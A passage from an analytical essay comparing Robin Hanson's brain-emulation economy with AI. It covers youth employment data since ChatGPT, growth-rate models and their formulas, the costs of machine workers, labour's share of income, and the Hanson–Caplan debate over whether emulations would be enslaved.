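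Hanson thinks AI will follow the second pattern because most innovation has. In every academic field, most papers receive few citations, and the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total. The speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. Big ideas also usually need many small ones to make them work, which makes progress smoother still. He thinks the same is true of tools and skills, with most of the value in the many specific ones and little in the most general. On his blog, he called it "pretty crazy", though not impossible, to expect one team to find a few insights and quickly build a system that does almost all mental work better than anyone else's.

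He also told Open Philanthropy that for most of history, other groups have copied an innovation or traded with the innovator, so the innovator's lead was significant but not decisive. This is a reason to doubt that one AI company would take over the economy, but not a reason to expect workers to keep their jobs for longer. If every AI company copied a breakthrough within months, employers everywhere could buy the result sooner.

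General-purpose trained models are the obvious counterexample to Hanson's view. One model can write code, translate and answer customers' questions, and its successor can be better at all three on the day it comes out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a rise from 4.4% to 71.7% in AI's performance on software engineering benchmarks between 2023 and 2024. Hanson said in the AI Impacts interview that he could change his view of intelligence if he saw examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. The transformer, together with the methods for training it on huge amounts of data, looks like one. His evidence from citations is also weak on this point, because a citation doesn't record how much difference an idea made.

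But a jump in ability does not necessarily cause a jump in unemployment. The benchmark score rose sixteenfold in a year, yet employment in the occupations most exposed to AI kept growing. So trained models are good evidence against Hanson's claim about how innovation happens, but they have not yet refuted his claim that AI would replace workers gradually.

### Employment since ChatGPT

In 2019 Hanson wanted more research tracking the automation of American jobs over time, as a possible measure of AI progress. Several groups now do something close to this. In their August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which handles payrolls for American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could automate their tasks.

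Total employment in these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

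The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. The researchers also compared occupations using data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people, and was flat or rising in those where it mostly helps people do them.

AI may not have caused all of this divergence. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, and when the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9, which is not clearly different from zero. Some of the divergence also predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and neither interest rates nor education obviously explains why the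 losses are concentrated where AI automates work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

French researchers from the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris found a similar pattern by combining administrative records of hiring and departures, from January 2019 to March 2026, with a survey of how firms use AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21–29 fell by 28% after November 2022 in the most exposed occupations, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. The exposed occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the difference in hiring shrinks with age.

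Young people are finding it harder to get hired, but the number of jobs has hardly changed. Fewer people were leaving as well, so the 28% fall in hiring does not by itself show rapid replacement. In the same age group, the number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. The team's own summary, Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026), adds that total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

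Canadian studies give more reason to doubt that AI is responsible. In Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. They could not separate any effect of AI from the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change or trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study found that young people were having more trouble getting hired, but that AI was not necessarily the reason (CityNews, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, November 2026). The Bank of Canada did find that the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed occupations since 2019. As in the United States and France, people in these occupations mainly had more trouble getting a job, while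 those who had one lost or left it about as often as workers in other occupations.

Call centres are a more direct test, because chatbots do much of the same work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, estimates in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that the world's call centres employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in line with other office employment before ChatGPT, but it has since stalled or fallen while other office employment has grown.

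Even this is slow compared with the em example. At the average pace since the peak, call-centre employment would take about 32 years to halve, although the decline is speeding up and the latest quarter's was the steepest so far. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing. This is compatible with a global decline in call-centre employment, because the industry does more than run call centres and the decline began in rich countries. Gradual replacement can still hurt workers. Revelio Labs found that half of the call-centre workers who change jobs in middle-income countries move to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

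The American payroll data cover 43 months since ChatGPT came out, almost as long as the four-year wave in the em example. In that time ems would have become cheaper than people in most jobs, but total employment in ADP's firms grew. If AI caused the fall in youth hiring, it has begun to replace people gradually, and mostly by reducing openings for newcomers.

We can infer much less about the end of the changeover from its start. All these studies measure the effects of AI that still needs people to direct and correct it. Employment would look much the same today whether AI was going to take over one group of tasks after another for decades or was about to gain the last abilities it lacked. Counting jobs also misses changes within them, since a programmer who lets AI write most of her code still counts as one programmer. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*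 (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms have adopted AI only modestly. AI can replace workers, but it can also make them more productive and so increase demand for them.

If firms could hire complete AI workers, experienced workers would probably start losing their jobs in many occupations at once, a change that would be recognisable in employment figures. None of these studies has found this so far.

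## How fast would the economy grow under each?

Hanson expects an em economy to double in size every few weeks, while today's world economy takes nearly 20 years. With either ems or other AI, growth would speed up mainly because once machines can do nearly all jobs, factories can make workers as well as tools, so a shortage of people no longer limits output. With known production methods, a fully automated economy could perhaps double in a little under a year. Doubling in weeks would require factories unlike any that exist today. AI has the better chance of growing that fast, because developers can keep improving its design, while an em's owner mostly has to wait for cheaper hardware.

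### Past growth eras

Hanson bases his figure of a few weeks on how much growth sped up in past eras and on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by foraging, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up roughly 250-fold in the shift to farming and 60-fold in the shift to industry.

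In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson concludes that another jump of this size would make the economy double every week to every month. The arithmetic doesn't quite work, because dividing a 15-year doubling time by 250 gives three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. His range roughly follows if we start from 6.3 years, the industrial doubling time in one of the two curves he fitted. That curve blends three growth trends, with slow or fast transitions between eras, while the other adds four trends together.

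| | Four trends, added | Three trends, blended |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers' doubling time | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farmers' doubling time | 860 years | 909 years |
| Intermediate doubling time | 58 years | None |
| Industrial doubling time | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Growth from 1900 to 2000, predicted from earlier data (actual: 37-fold) | 35-fold | 22-fold |
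| Possible doubling times in the next era | 3 weeks, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

The two curves fit about equally well, but only the blended one gives a doubling time of weeks in every case. Hanson prefers it, even though it did worse when he used data up to 1900 to predict the next century. It also implies that the newest trend would overtake the older one only in 2020, so growth should have been speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years. There was little sign of this by 2020. Open Philanthropy estimates that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a doubling time of 19 years.

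Three past transitions are a small sample, and one of them isn't economic. Hanson includes the change from the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years, to the growth of the human population. The data are also poor, because researchers have no records of output for most of the period and infer it from population estimates. For the time before 10,000 BC, those estimates rest largely on genetic evidence.

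Others read the same history as one continuous acceleration, in which growth gets faster as the economy gets larger. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one commenter described fitting such a curve to world output since 10,000 BC. In that fit, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. But when the commenter used only data up to 1700, the curve implied that output as high as 1820's was rather unlikely. The commenter therefore accepted that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, but noted that nobody has a simple theory of why it would, and that the episodes may all be over.

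In another version of his abstract, Hanson writes only that the record "weakly suggests" a much faster era within the next century. That seems about right. Growth rates have risen a hundredfold before, so a forecast of unprecedented growth isn't absurd for that reason alone. But there are so few cases, and two equally good curves give such different results, that we can't tell from history whether the next doubling time would be weeks or years, or whether growth will jump again at all.

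### How quickly factories can copy themselves

Hanson's other argument is that if a factory can make its own mass in machinery within weeks, and machine workers can staff whatever it builds, the number of factories could double in about the same time.

Mass is a crude measure, though, because a factory that has made its own weight in cars has not made another car factory, and the industries that supply it with steel, chips and electricity may take much longer to expand. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on LessWrong, accounts for these links with government tables of what industries buy from one another. It assumes that machines do all the work but production methods stay the same. The economy's physical capital would then double in about ten months if plants ran as hard as in an emergency, stopping only for maintenance, cooling and tool changes, and in six months if every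 plant ran every hour of the week. A real robot economy would probably fall between the two.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives a similar estimate using a different method. With today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct the work, robots that build robots might double their numbers in about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

A doubling time of weeks would require different machinery. One reader of the LessWrong series, commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, also estimated that a machine shop would take about a year to copy itself. Running it day and night shortened that time, but making everything smaller shortened it most. Most industrial processes run about five times faster at a fifth of the size, although ovens and electric motors are exceptions. At that size, the reader's estimated doubling time fell to about five weeks.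 The products would weigh 125 times less, so the tiny factories would be useful mainly for making more tiny factories until there were enough to build larger things.

Ems would suit such places. According to Hanson, the natural body for an em running at 1,000 times human speed is about a millimetre tall. AI could presumably control equally small machines. Forethought expects doubling in days or weeks only in the last stage of industrial growth, when very small machines can build almost any structure that physics permits. Hanson's physical argument therefore supports a doubling time of about a year much better than one of a few weeks.

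### Why machine workers speed up growth

Economists often describe an economy's output with the formula

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly output depends on capital. If α is one third, doubling capital alone raises output by only about 26%, because the same people have to operate twice as many machines.

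Suppose that the number of workers is fixed. In the long run, capital and output grow at the same rate g, so g = g_A + α·g, where g_A is the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

g = g_A / (1−α)

If α is one third and technology improves by 2% a year, output grows by 3% a year and doubles every 23 years. People could save more and build more machines, which would make them richer, but growth would eventually return to 3%.

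More workers would help, but people take decades to raise. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than 10–20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machine intelligence can substitute for human labour. An essay for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, by a writer who learned the argument largely from Hanson, says that human-level AI "closes the loop" of growth because the economy can then use its output to make every important input, including labour.

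The formula shows what changes. Let S be the combined value of capital and machine workers, both built from output. Owners divide S between the two in whatever proportion yields most, which turns out to be a fraction α for capital and the rest for workers. If S doubles, capital and labour both double, and so does output. Output is then proportional to the total stock:

Y = B·S

where B is the yearly output from each unit of stock. (The economist Pascual Restrepo similarly finds that output becomes proportional to computing power.) If people save a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the stock wears out each year, the stock and the economy both grow at the rate

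g = s·B − δ

Suppose people save half of all output, that a year's output equals the value of the stock, and that 10% of the stock wears out each year. Growth is then 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4, or 40% a year. With continuous compounding, the economy doubles in about 1.7 years. It does so even if technology stops improving, because each new machine now comes with a new worker to run it.

Monthly doubling is far more demanding, since it requires a continuous growth rate of about 830% a year. Even if people saved everything and nothing wore out, a year's output would have to be more than eight times the value of the capital stock. All the factories, robots, computers and power stations together would have to be worth only about six weeks of output, whereas capital in today's rich countries is worth several years of output. With the saving and depreciation rates in the example, a year's output would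 have to be nearly 17 times the stock.

Cheaper workers would raise B, since the same spending would buy more labour. If α is one third, halving the cost of a machine worker raises B by about 59%. In the example, growth would rise from 40% to about 69% a year, and the economy would double every year. The cost would have to fall about 70-fold for the economy to double every month.

This last figure overstates how much cheap labour would speed up growth, because the formula assumes that more workers can always make up for a shortage of machinery. For the economy to double every month, a typical factory would have to produce about 50 times its own value in a year. If adding workers couldn't achieve that, the time it takes a factory to copy itself would limit growth, however little the workers cost.

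### Hanson's 2001 model

Hanson's earlier model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, is more cautious and covers both ems and other AI. It assumes that doubling every input raises output by only about 71%, so machine workers alone can't produce runaway growth. Labour has a weight of 0.25 in production, ordinary capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. The model also assumes that the population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year.

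Before machines can replace people, the growth rate is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3%

and output doubles every 16 years. Afterwards, labour is something that computers provide, so its weight moves from people to computers:

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45%

After the changeover, output doubles every 18 months. If customers still want some services from real people, so that human labour keeps a weight of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months. If all the weights are a fifth larger and the growth rate before the changeover is kept about the same, the doubling time falls below six months.

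Nearly all the extra growth comes from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling once the changeover was complete, the second calculation would give 1% / 0.23, or about 4.3%, which is no faster than before. In Hanson's model, growth stays fast only while computing keeps getting cheaper, because something scarce (perhaps land or minerals) limits output. In the simpler model, being able to build workers is enough for rapid growth, because doubling every input doubles output.

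Hanson also considered what would happen if machines took over jobs gradually. He assumed that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job at the 75th percentile as in one at the 25th. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of all types of job to doing three quarters in four years. Growth would therefore speed up gradually over those four years.

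### What each kind of worker costs

Machine workers start replacing people only once they cost about as much or less, so emulations and AI would cost roughly the same at that point. Whether emulations or AI come first matters more for what happens afterward.

The two scenarios differ widely in cost on present hardware. Even the simplest model of a human brain would cost roughly $40 million per working year to run. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars to build, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. That last price depends on mass production and much cheaper hardware.

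In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) count how many AI agents a single chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model that can carry out tasks. Using projected shipments of memory, the scarcest component, they estimate that the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could supply as many working hours as 140–700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could supply as many hours as 8 billion employees.

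Their revenue figures imply a price of roughly $20,000–190,000 a year per full-time worker. If a fifth of the chips served paying customers at current prices, they would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year and supply the hours of 28–140 million employees. Even the higher price per worker is about 200 times lower than the cost of the simplest human brain model. This comparison overstates AI's advantage because an hour from an AI agent is not yet worth an hour from a competent employee in most jobs, though emulations can't currently do any jobs.

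AI is also getting cheaper very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year on average. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

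Better algorithms explain much of this. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributes about a threefold yearly fall to algorithms. Specialised chips, or simpler models of brain cells that still worked, could make an em cheaper to run, but its owner can't redesign the mind itself. Once engineers had found those savings, further falls in cost would have to come mainly from hardware.

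Hanson's 2001 formula gives an em economy a doubling time of 18 months if hardware prices halve every two years, as he assumed. If the cost of machine workers instead falls 13-fold a year, the doubling time drops to about 12 weeks. But Roodman and Bye found that the fall slows to 4.7-fold a year once a level of performance is two years old. At that rate, the economy would double in about four and a half months.

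These AI figures are optimistic, partly because factories would have to keep up. The cost of a test answer may also fall much faster than the cost of a finished job. One reader of Roodman and Bye pointed out that real work includes failed attempts, checking, and a person who approves the result. Another asked how much of the price fall came from AI companies selling at a loss. For both reasons, the 13-fold fall is a poor guide to the cost of labour, but even a threefold yearly fall would be about three times as fast as the fall in hardware prices that Hanson assumed.

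### More workers or better workers

Because ems are hard to improve, an em economy would grow largely by making more of them. Hanson expects its growth to depend more on additional inputs and less on innovation than growth does today, although innovation would still matter a great deal. He also calls it a myth that faster-thinking ems would make the economy grow much faster. A faster em costs proportionally more to run, so the same money buys about the same amount of work.

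According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, the potential AI workforce doubles about every five and a half months, even before better algorithms let the same chips do more. But this workforce can grow so fast only because it is still small and draws on the savings of a much larger economy. If machine workers made up most of the economy, they would have to pay for their own expansion and could not keep growing this fast.

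AI could also do the research that makes AI cheaper, which would lead to still more research. Hanson tried a form of this feedback in one version of his 2001 model by letting technology improve with experience. When he reduced the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time fell from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth accelerated without limit. He set this version aside to keep his estimates conservative, which seems wise, since such a small change in one number altered the results so much. But it shows why people who expect AI to automate its own development also expect very fast growth.

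Ems could do research too, including on AI. Hanson assumes AI research would take them a long time, measured in their own experience. If it didn't, an em economy would soon get the benefits of AI as well, and the difference in growth between the two scenarios would be temporary.

### What could slow growth down

Some work may stay slow. In the formulas above, plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another, but this isn't always possible. Suppose a tenth of all work needed humans and no amount of other work could replace it. People could all move into that tenth and output could grow tenfold, but then growth would stop. Hanson's estimate of 27 months allows for some human jobs, but it assumes that customers keep spending the same share of their money on them.

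This problem is probably worse for AI in its early stages. An AI that lacked a few abilities could leave essential tasks to people for years, whereas an em could do everything the person it was copied from could do. With ems, the tasks left to people would mostly be those for which customers insist on a real human. The Niskanen Center essay gives the example of yoga teaching, where recorded classes seem to have increased demand for teachers. People might pay a lot for such services, but a shortage of yoga teachers probably wouldn't stop factories from being built. Tasks that take a fixed time, such as testing a drug for two years, are a more serious obstacle, because neither kind of machine worker can speed them up.

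Physical work needs bodies in both scenarios. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If that continued, annual production would reach a billion in eight years. Epoch AI warns that the trend starts from a tiny and unusual base. In the mature robotic arm industry, annual production was 570,000 and doubling only every eight years.

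Energy and materials also limit growth. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that one gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $41 billion. He expects American developers to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. Together with projects that finish later, this would take an average of 3.6% of American output a year, a larger share than the country's canal, railway or electrification booms took. If an economy doubled every month and its data-centre capacity kept pace, that capacity would grow from one gigawatt to 183 in under eight months.

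New power stations must also generate enough energy to replace what was used to build them. If a solar panel takes a year to do so, an economy running on solar power can't double its energy supply in less than about eight months, even if it uses all its power to make panels. Monthly doubling would require panels that replaced that energy in about six weeks. Minerals could run short too. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, but expected manufacturers to use less as prices rose. An economy might still manage a few very fast doublings by starting with the richest ores and the best sites, but it probably couldn't keep up that pace for long without new technology.

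Governments could also refuse permission for mines, power lines and robot factories, but rules in one country would not be enough to slow the world economy. If a region with 1% of world output doubled its output every year while everywhere else grew by 3%, it would produce more than the rest of the world combined after about seven years. Regulation would therefore have to be nearly worldwide, or the region would have to depend on imports that other countries could withhold. Advanced chips might well be such an import at first.

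The economist Bryan Caplan rejected the forecast on Econlib in 2016, saying that the world economy would never double in a year, let alone a month, whatever happened with AI. He saw too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks, and thought Hanson had nothing like the evidence such an extraordinary claim needs. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked which bottleneck no amount of technological progress could double in a year, and suggested that advanced nanotechnology or biotechnology would remove the physical ones. Another reader argued that an em needs only hardware, electricity and connected space, and thought it reasonable that an economy could double these every month.

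Caplan is right that the evidence for monthly doubling is weak. It comes from three transitions, one of them biological, and from a comparison of masses that leaves out most of what factories need. His "never" is much harder to defend for yearly doubling. The estimates of six to ten months are based on existing production methods, and even with some bottlenecks the economy could still double within a year. His objection is strongest on political grounds, since people might choose slower growth.

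### AI and economic growth so far

None of this acceleration has shown up yet. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about 2.5% of American output, or $840 billion a year, with about half of that above the earlier trend. Yet by the third quarter of 2026 the extra spending had raised output by only about 0.3%.

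Most of the extra spending goes on imported equipment; Furman assumes three quarters. When an American company buys a foreign server, investment and imports rise by the same amount, so the purchase adds nothing to American output. The rise in share prices that came with the boom has also encouraged people to spend more, and including this doubles the effect to 0.6%. The imported chips add to output in the countries that make them, so the effect on the world economy is larger than the American figure.

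Furman's figures measure demand for chips and buildings, and leave out what the chips produce. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

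Headline productivity figures can mislead. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But a measure that adjusts for how much capital workers use, and for how hard existing staff and equipment are worked, grew by only 0.07%.

Most economists don't expect an explosion later either. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, most expect AI to add a few percentage points of growth at best, about as much as earlier technologies with many uses. If investment in data centres keeps growing, Furman's simulation puts American output about 0.7% higher by the end of 2028 than it would otherwise have been, again without counting gains in productivity. These forecasts differ from Hanson's mainly in what they assume AI will be able to do. If AI only helps people work faster,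 the supply of workers still limits the economy, so the first growth formula applies. The second would apply only if machines replaced nearly all workers.

Early growth of that second kind would be easy to miss. An automated part of the economy that doubled every year would add about one percentage point to overall growth when it made up 1% of the economy. Just over three years later, it would make up 10% and add about ten points. AI companies may reach 1% soon. Li and Bye calculate that if the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion, or around 1% of world output, by the end of 2027. The chips already planned could earn several times that at current prices, if customers find enough work for them.

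## Who earns the income, and how do retired humans live?

In both scenarios, cheap copying pushes wages towards the cost of running a machine worker, so most people would have to live on what they own or what others give them. AI's earnings go to its owners, but brain emulations that nobody owns would earn wages themselves, so wages could make up a larger share of income than they do today. Timing matters more to people with small savings, who could run out of money if wages stop before investment returns rise.

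### Why copying lowers wages

A good lawyer today earns far more than it costs to keep her alive, because other people can't quickly become good lawyers. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines that one lawyer is an em and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living on its earnings, even if it starts out owing money for its own hardware. As long as lawyers earn more than a copy needs for that, she or another em who reasons the same way keeps agreeing to new copies, and the competition pushes fees down to the lowest wage that any capable em will accept. There are then more lawyers than before, but many of the old ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of the new ones are copies of one person.

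The lower limit on a machine worker's wage is the cost of the computing, energy and cooling it needs. Hanson expects almost all em wages to fall to at most about four times this cost by the time 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers know 1,000 useful tweaks to an em's mind. The number of scanned people matters because copies of just one person could agree to limit how many copies are made and so keep their pay high.

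An em could live comfortably on such a wage, since a pleasant virtual home takes little computing. A human who did the same work would have to accept about the same pay, which might not cover food. Skilled ems would earn little more than others because they are just as easy to copy. According to a passage of the book quoted on Econlib, if firms now hire few lawyers relative to janitors because lawyers are expensive, an em economy would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

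One reader on Econlib (2016) noted that wages fall to subsistence in Thomas Malthus's theory because people want sex and have children. Ems don't reproduce that way, so the reader asked why anyone would want so many of them. Hanson had argued in a 1994 essay that investors would lend to the capable ems most willing to copy themselves and work for little, and that those ems would soon outnumber the rest. A few willing people are enough for this, so the objection would succeed only if governments restricted copying or nearly everyone refused.

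AI doesn't need a willing worker. A company can run another copy of a model whenever the copy earns more than it costs to run. But the price of the AI's work falls to that cost only if several companies can offer the same thing. A company with the only AI able to do a job could charge slightly less than a human's salary and keep the difference between that and the running cost. Its advantage might be brief if free-to-use models stayed only six to nine months behind the best ones.

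### How far human pay would fall

A person's work doesn't necessarily become worthless when a machine can do it. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, has to expand for the economy to keep growing; otherwise its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, can stay at the same level while everything else grows. He finds that computers eventually do all types of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

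The simplest case has only bottleneck work and one type of worker. Let Q be the economy's computing power, H the number of human workers, c the computing power needed to replace one of them, and v the value of what each unit of computing power produces. Once computers can do everything, output is

Y = v·(Q + c·H)

A worker is worth the computing power she saves, so her wage is v·c. The labour share, the fraction of all income paid for work, is

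c·H / (Q + c·H)

In the long run v and c settle at fixed values, so wages stop rising while Q and output continue to grow. The labour share is one half when computers can do as much work as all people together, and 1% when they can do 99 times as much. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain, about 10^21 for all the world's computers today, and perhaps 10^54 for computers in the very long run. At that level, the labour share would fall to practically zero.

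This limit also applies to supplementary work. People keep jobs such as waiting tables only while their pay is lower than the cost of the computing power that could replace them.

Even so, Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Suppose that 1% of workers, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before. They would produce what 1% of workers used to produce. In a competitive economy no such move can raise total output, so these workers must have been adding at least that much to output, and earning at least that much, before they moved.

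The argument fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land or energy, that the zone would have to take from the AI economy. Epoch AI argues that wages could then fall below what a human needs to survive. Suppose output is proportional to the number of workers, human or machine, to the power 0.8, multiplied by a fixed supply of land to the power 0.2. If machines raise the number of workers 1,000-fold, output and the income from land both grow about 250-fold, but each worker's wage falls by three quarters because each has far less land to work with. Epoch AI adds that in the short term the scarce input might be factories and equipment, if they take longer to build than AI takes to copy.

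Restrepo accepts this limitation, but replies that AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he says, the total of wages and income from scarce resources would still rise. In the land example, this total rises a great deal, but landowners get all of the gain. His result is therefore much less reassuring about people who own nothing than about people as a group.

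The value of c also differs between the scenarios. Developers can keep reducing the computing power that AI needs for a job, so AI could eventually push human wages lower than ems would, other things being equal.

### Who receives a machine worker's pay?

About 60% of the world's income now goes to workers. Hanson expects this share to rise in the em-first scenario, even though wages would fall. When labour is very cheap, employers use more of it and less of other equipment, and the labour share rises if the extra workers more than make up for the lower wages.

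Suppose an em produces $1,200 of work a year and costs $1,000 to run. If the em is free, it receives the $1,200 as wages, pays $1,000 to the owners of hardware and power stations, and keeps $200. If a company owns the em, the company receives the $1,200, pays the same $1,000, and keeps the $200. The work is the same, but the labour share of that income is 100% in the first case and zero in the second. The em's legal status only determines who keeps the $200, so one could infer little from a high labour share about how humans or ems lived.

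AI today is property, like an owned em. Its customers' payments go to its developer, chip makers, electricity suppliers and their shareholders. This is why labour's share of income falls to zero in Restrepo's model, even though his machines do the same work that ems would do.

If a law gave an AI a right to its earnings, the accounts would look more like those of the em economy. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel in June 2026 that for AI beings the result depends completely on how we do the accounting. The question of whether an AI should own its earnings may well arise if AI becomes conscious, as many of the people Caviola and Saad surveyed expected. But an AI's claim would be harder to define than an em's. An em remembers being a particular person who worked for pay, while lawmakers would have to decide whether an AI's wages belonged to the model, to each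 copy or to each session. There is also no obvious wage below which an AI would prefer not to work.

### Would ems be free workers?

In forecasting the labour share, Hanson assumes that ems own their earnings. Bryan Caplan (2016) thinks this unlikely and expects a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves. He argues that most people would not see ems as human or recognise them as human in law. Humans would also initially decide whose brains to copy, so they could choose docile people. Owners could measure an em's ability by testing a few dozen copies under extreme threats, then punish any copy that did worse. Caplan doesn't believe ems would be conscious, so he calls this a great outcome, in which humans would be rich and safe and nobody would suffer.

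Hanson's main reply is that enslaving ems would bring little profit. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* on Overcoming Bias, he borrows an account of Russian serfdom from the economist Paul Krugman. Serfdom had faded in crowded medieval Europe, where a free worker cost little more than his food. In the 16th century Russia gained huge areas of farmland, which made labour scarce. Wages would have risen, so landowners tied the peasants to the land. Hanson applies the same reasoning to ems. If an em cost $10 a year to run but earned $100, many people would be tempted to copy ems secretly and force them to work. If wages were close to $10, they would gain little by doing so. He therefore opposes minimum wages for ems. He told Gizmodo that employers would evade a minimum wage with hidden copies and that enforcement might have to be draconian.

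This argument works only when wages are very close to the hardware cost. Hanson's own range allows wages of up to four times that cost, and at that wage an owner who paid only for hardware could keep three quarters of the em's earnings. The temptation to do so would be even greater at the start, when a $100,000 job might go to an em that cost $10,000 to run. Ems would therefore be in the most danger in the first years of an em economy, which is also when governments would write the laws.

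In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson thinks ordinary debt would motivate ems about as well as slavery, and he expects most em jobs to be complex. Owners controlled slaves through pain mostly in simple work such as rowing or picking cotton. In complex jobs they usually gave slaves some discretion and let them keep part of what they earned, because motivation mattered more. The first ems would also be successful people who had volunteered for a scan in a world that forbids slavery. Hanson estimates that slaves make up about 0.3% of the world's population today, compared with about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South.

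Caplan answers that studies of motivation mostly cover workers who can quit. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did extremely complex work quickly while fearing for their lives. But one reader of his post noted that human owners would struggle to supervise fast ems. If an owner checked once a day, an em running at 1,000 times human speed would go about 2.7 subjective years between checks. Owners would have to rely on em managers, who might sympathise with the workers.

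Neither economist shows what the law would be. Hanson claimed only that there was no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves, not that all of them would be free. He gives economic reasons why slavery would be less attractive, but it could also arise by default if courts treated an em as its owner's software. Once wages were near the hardware cost, human retirees would receive much the same income whether ems were free or enslaved, but the difference for the ems would be enormous.

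### What would people still pay humans for?

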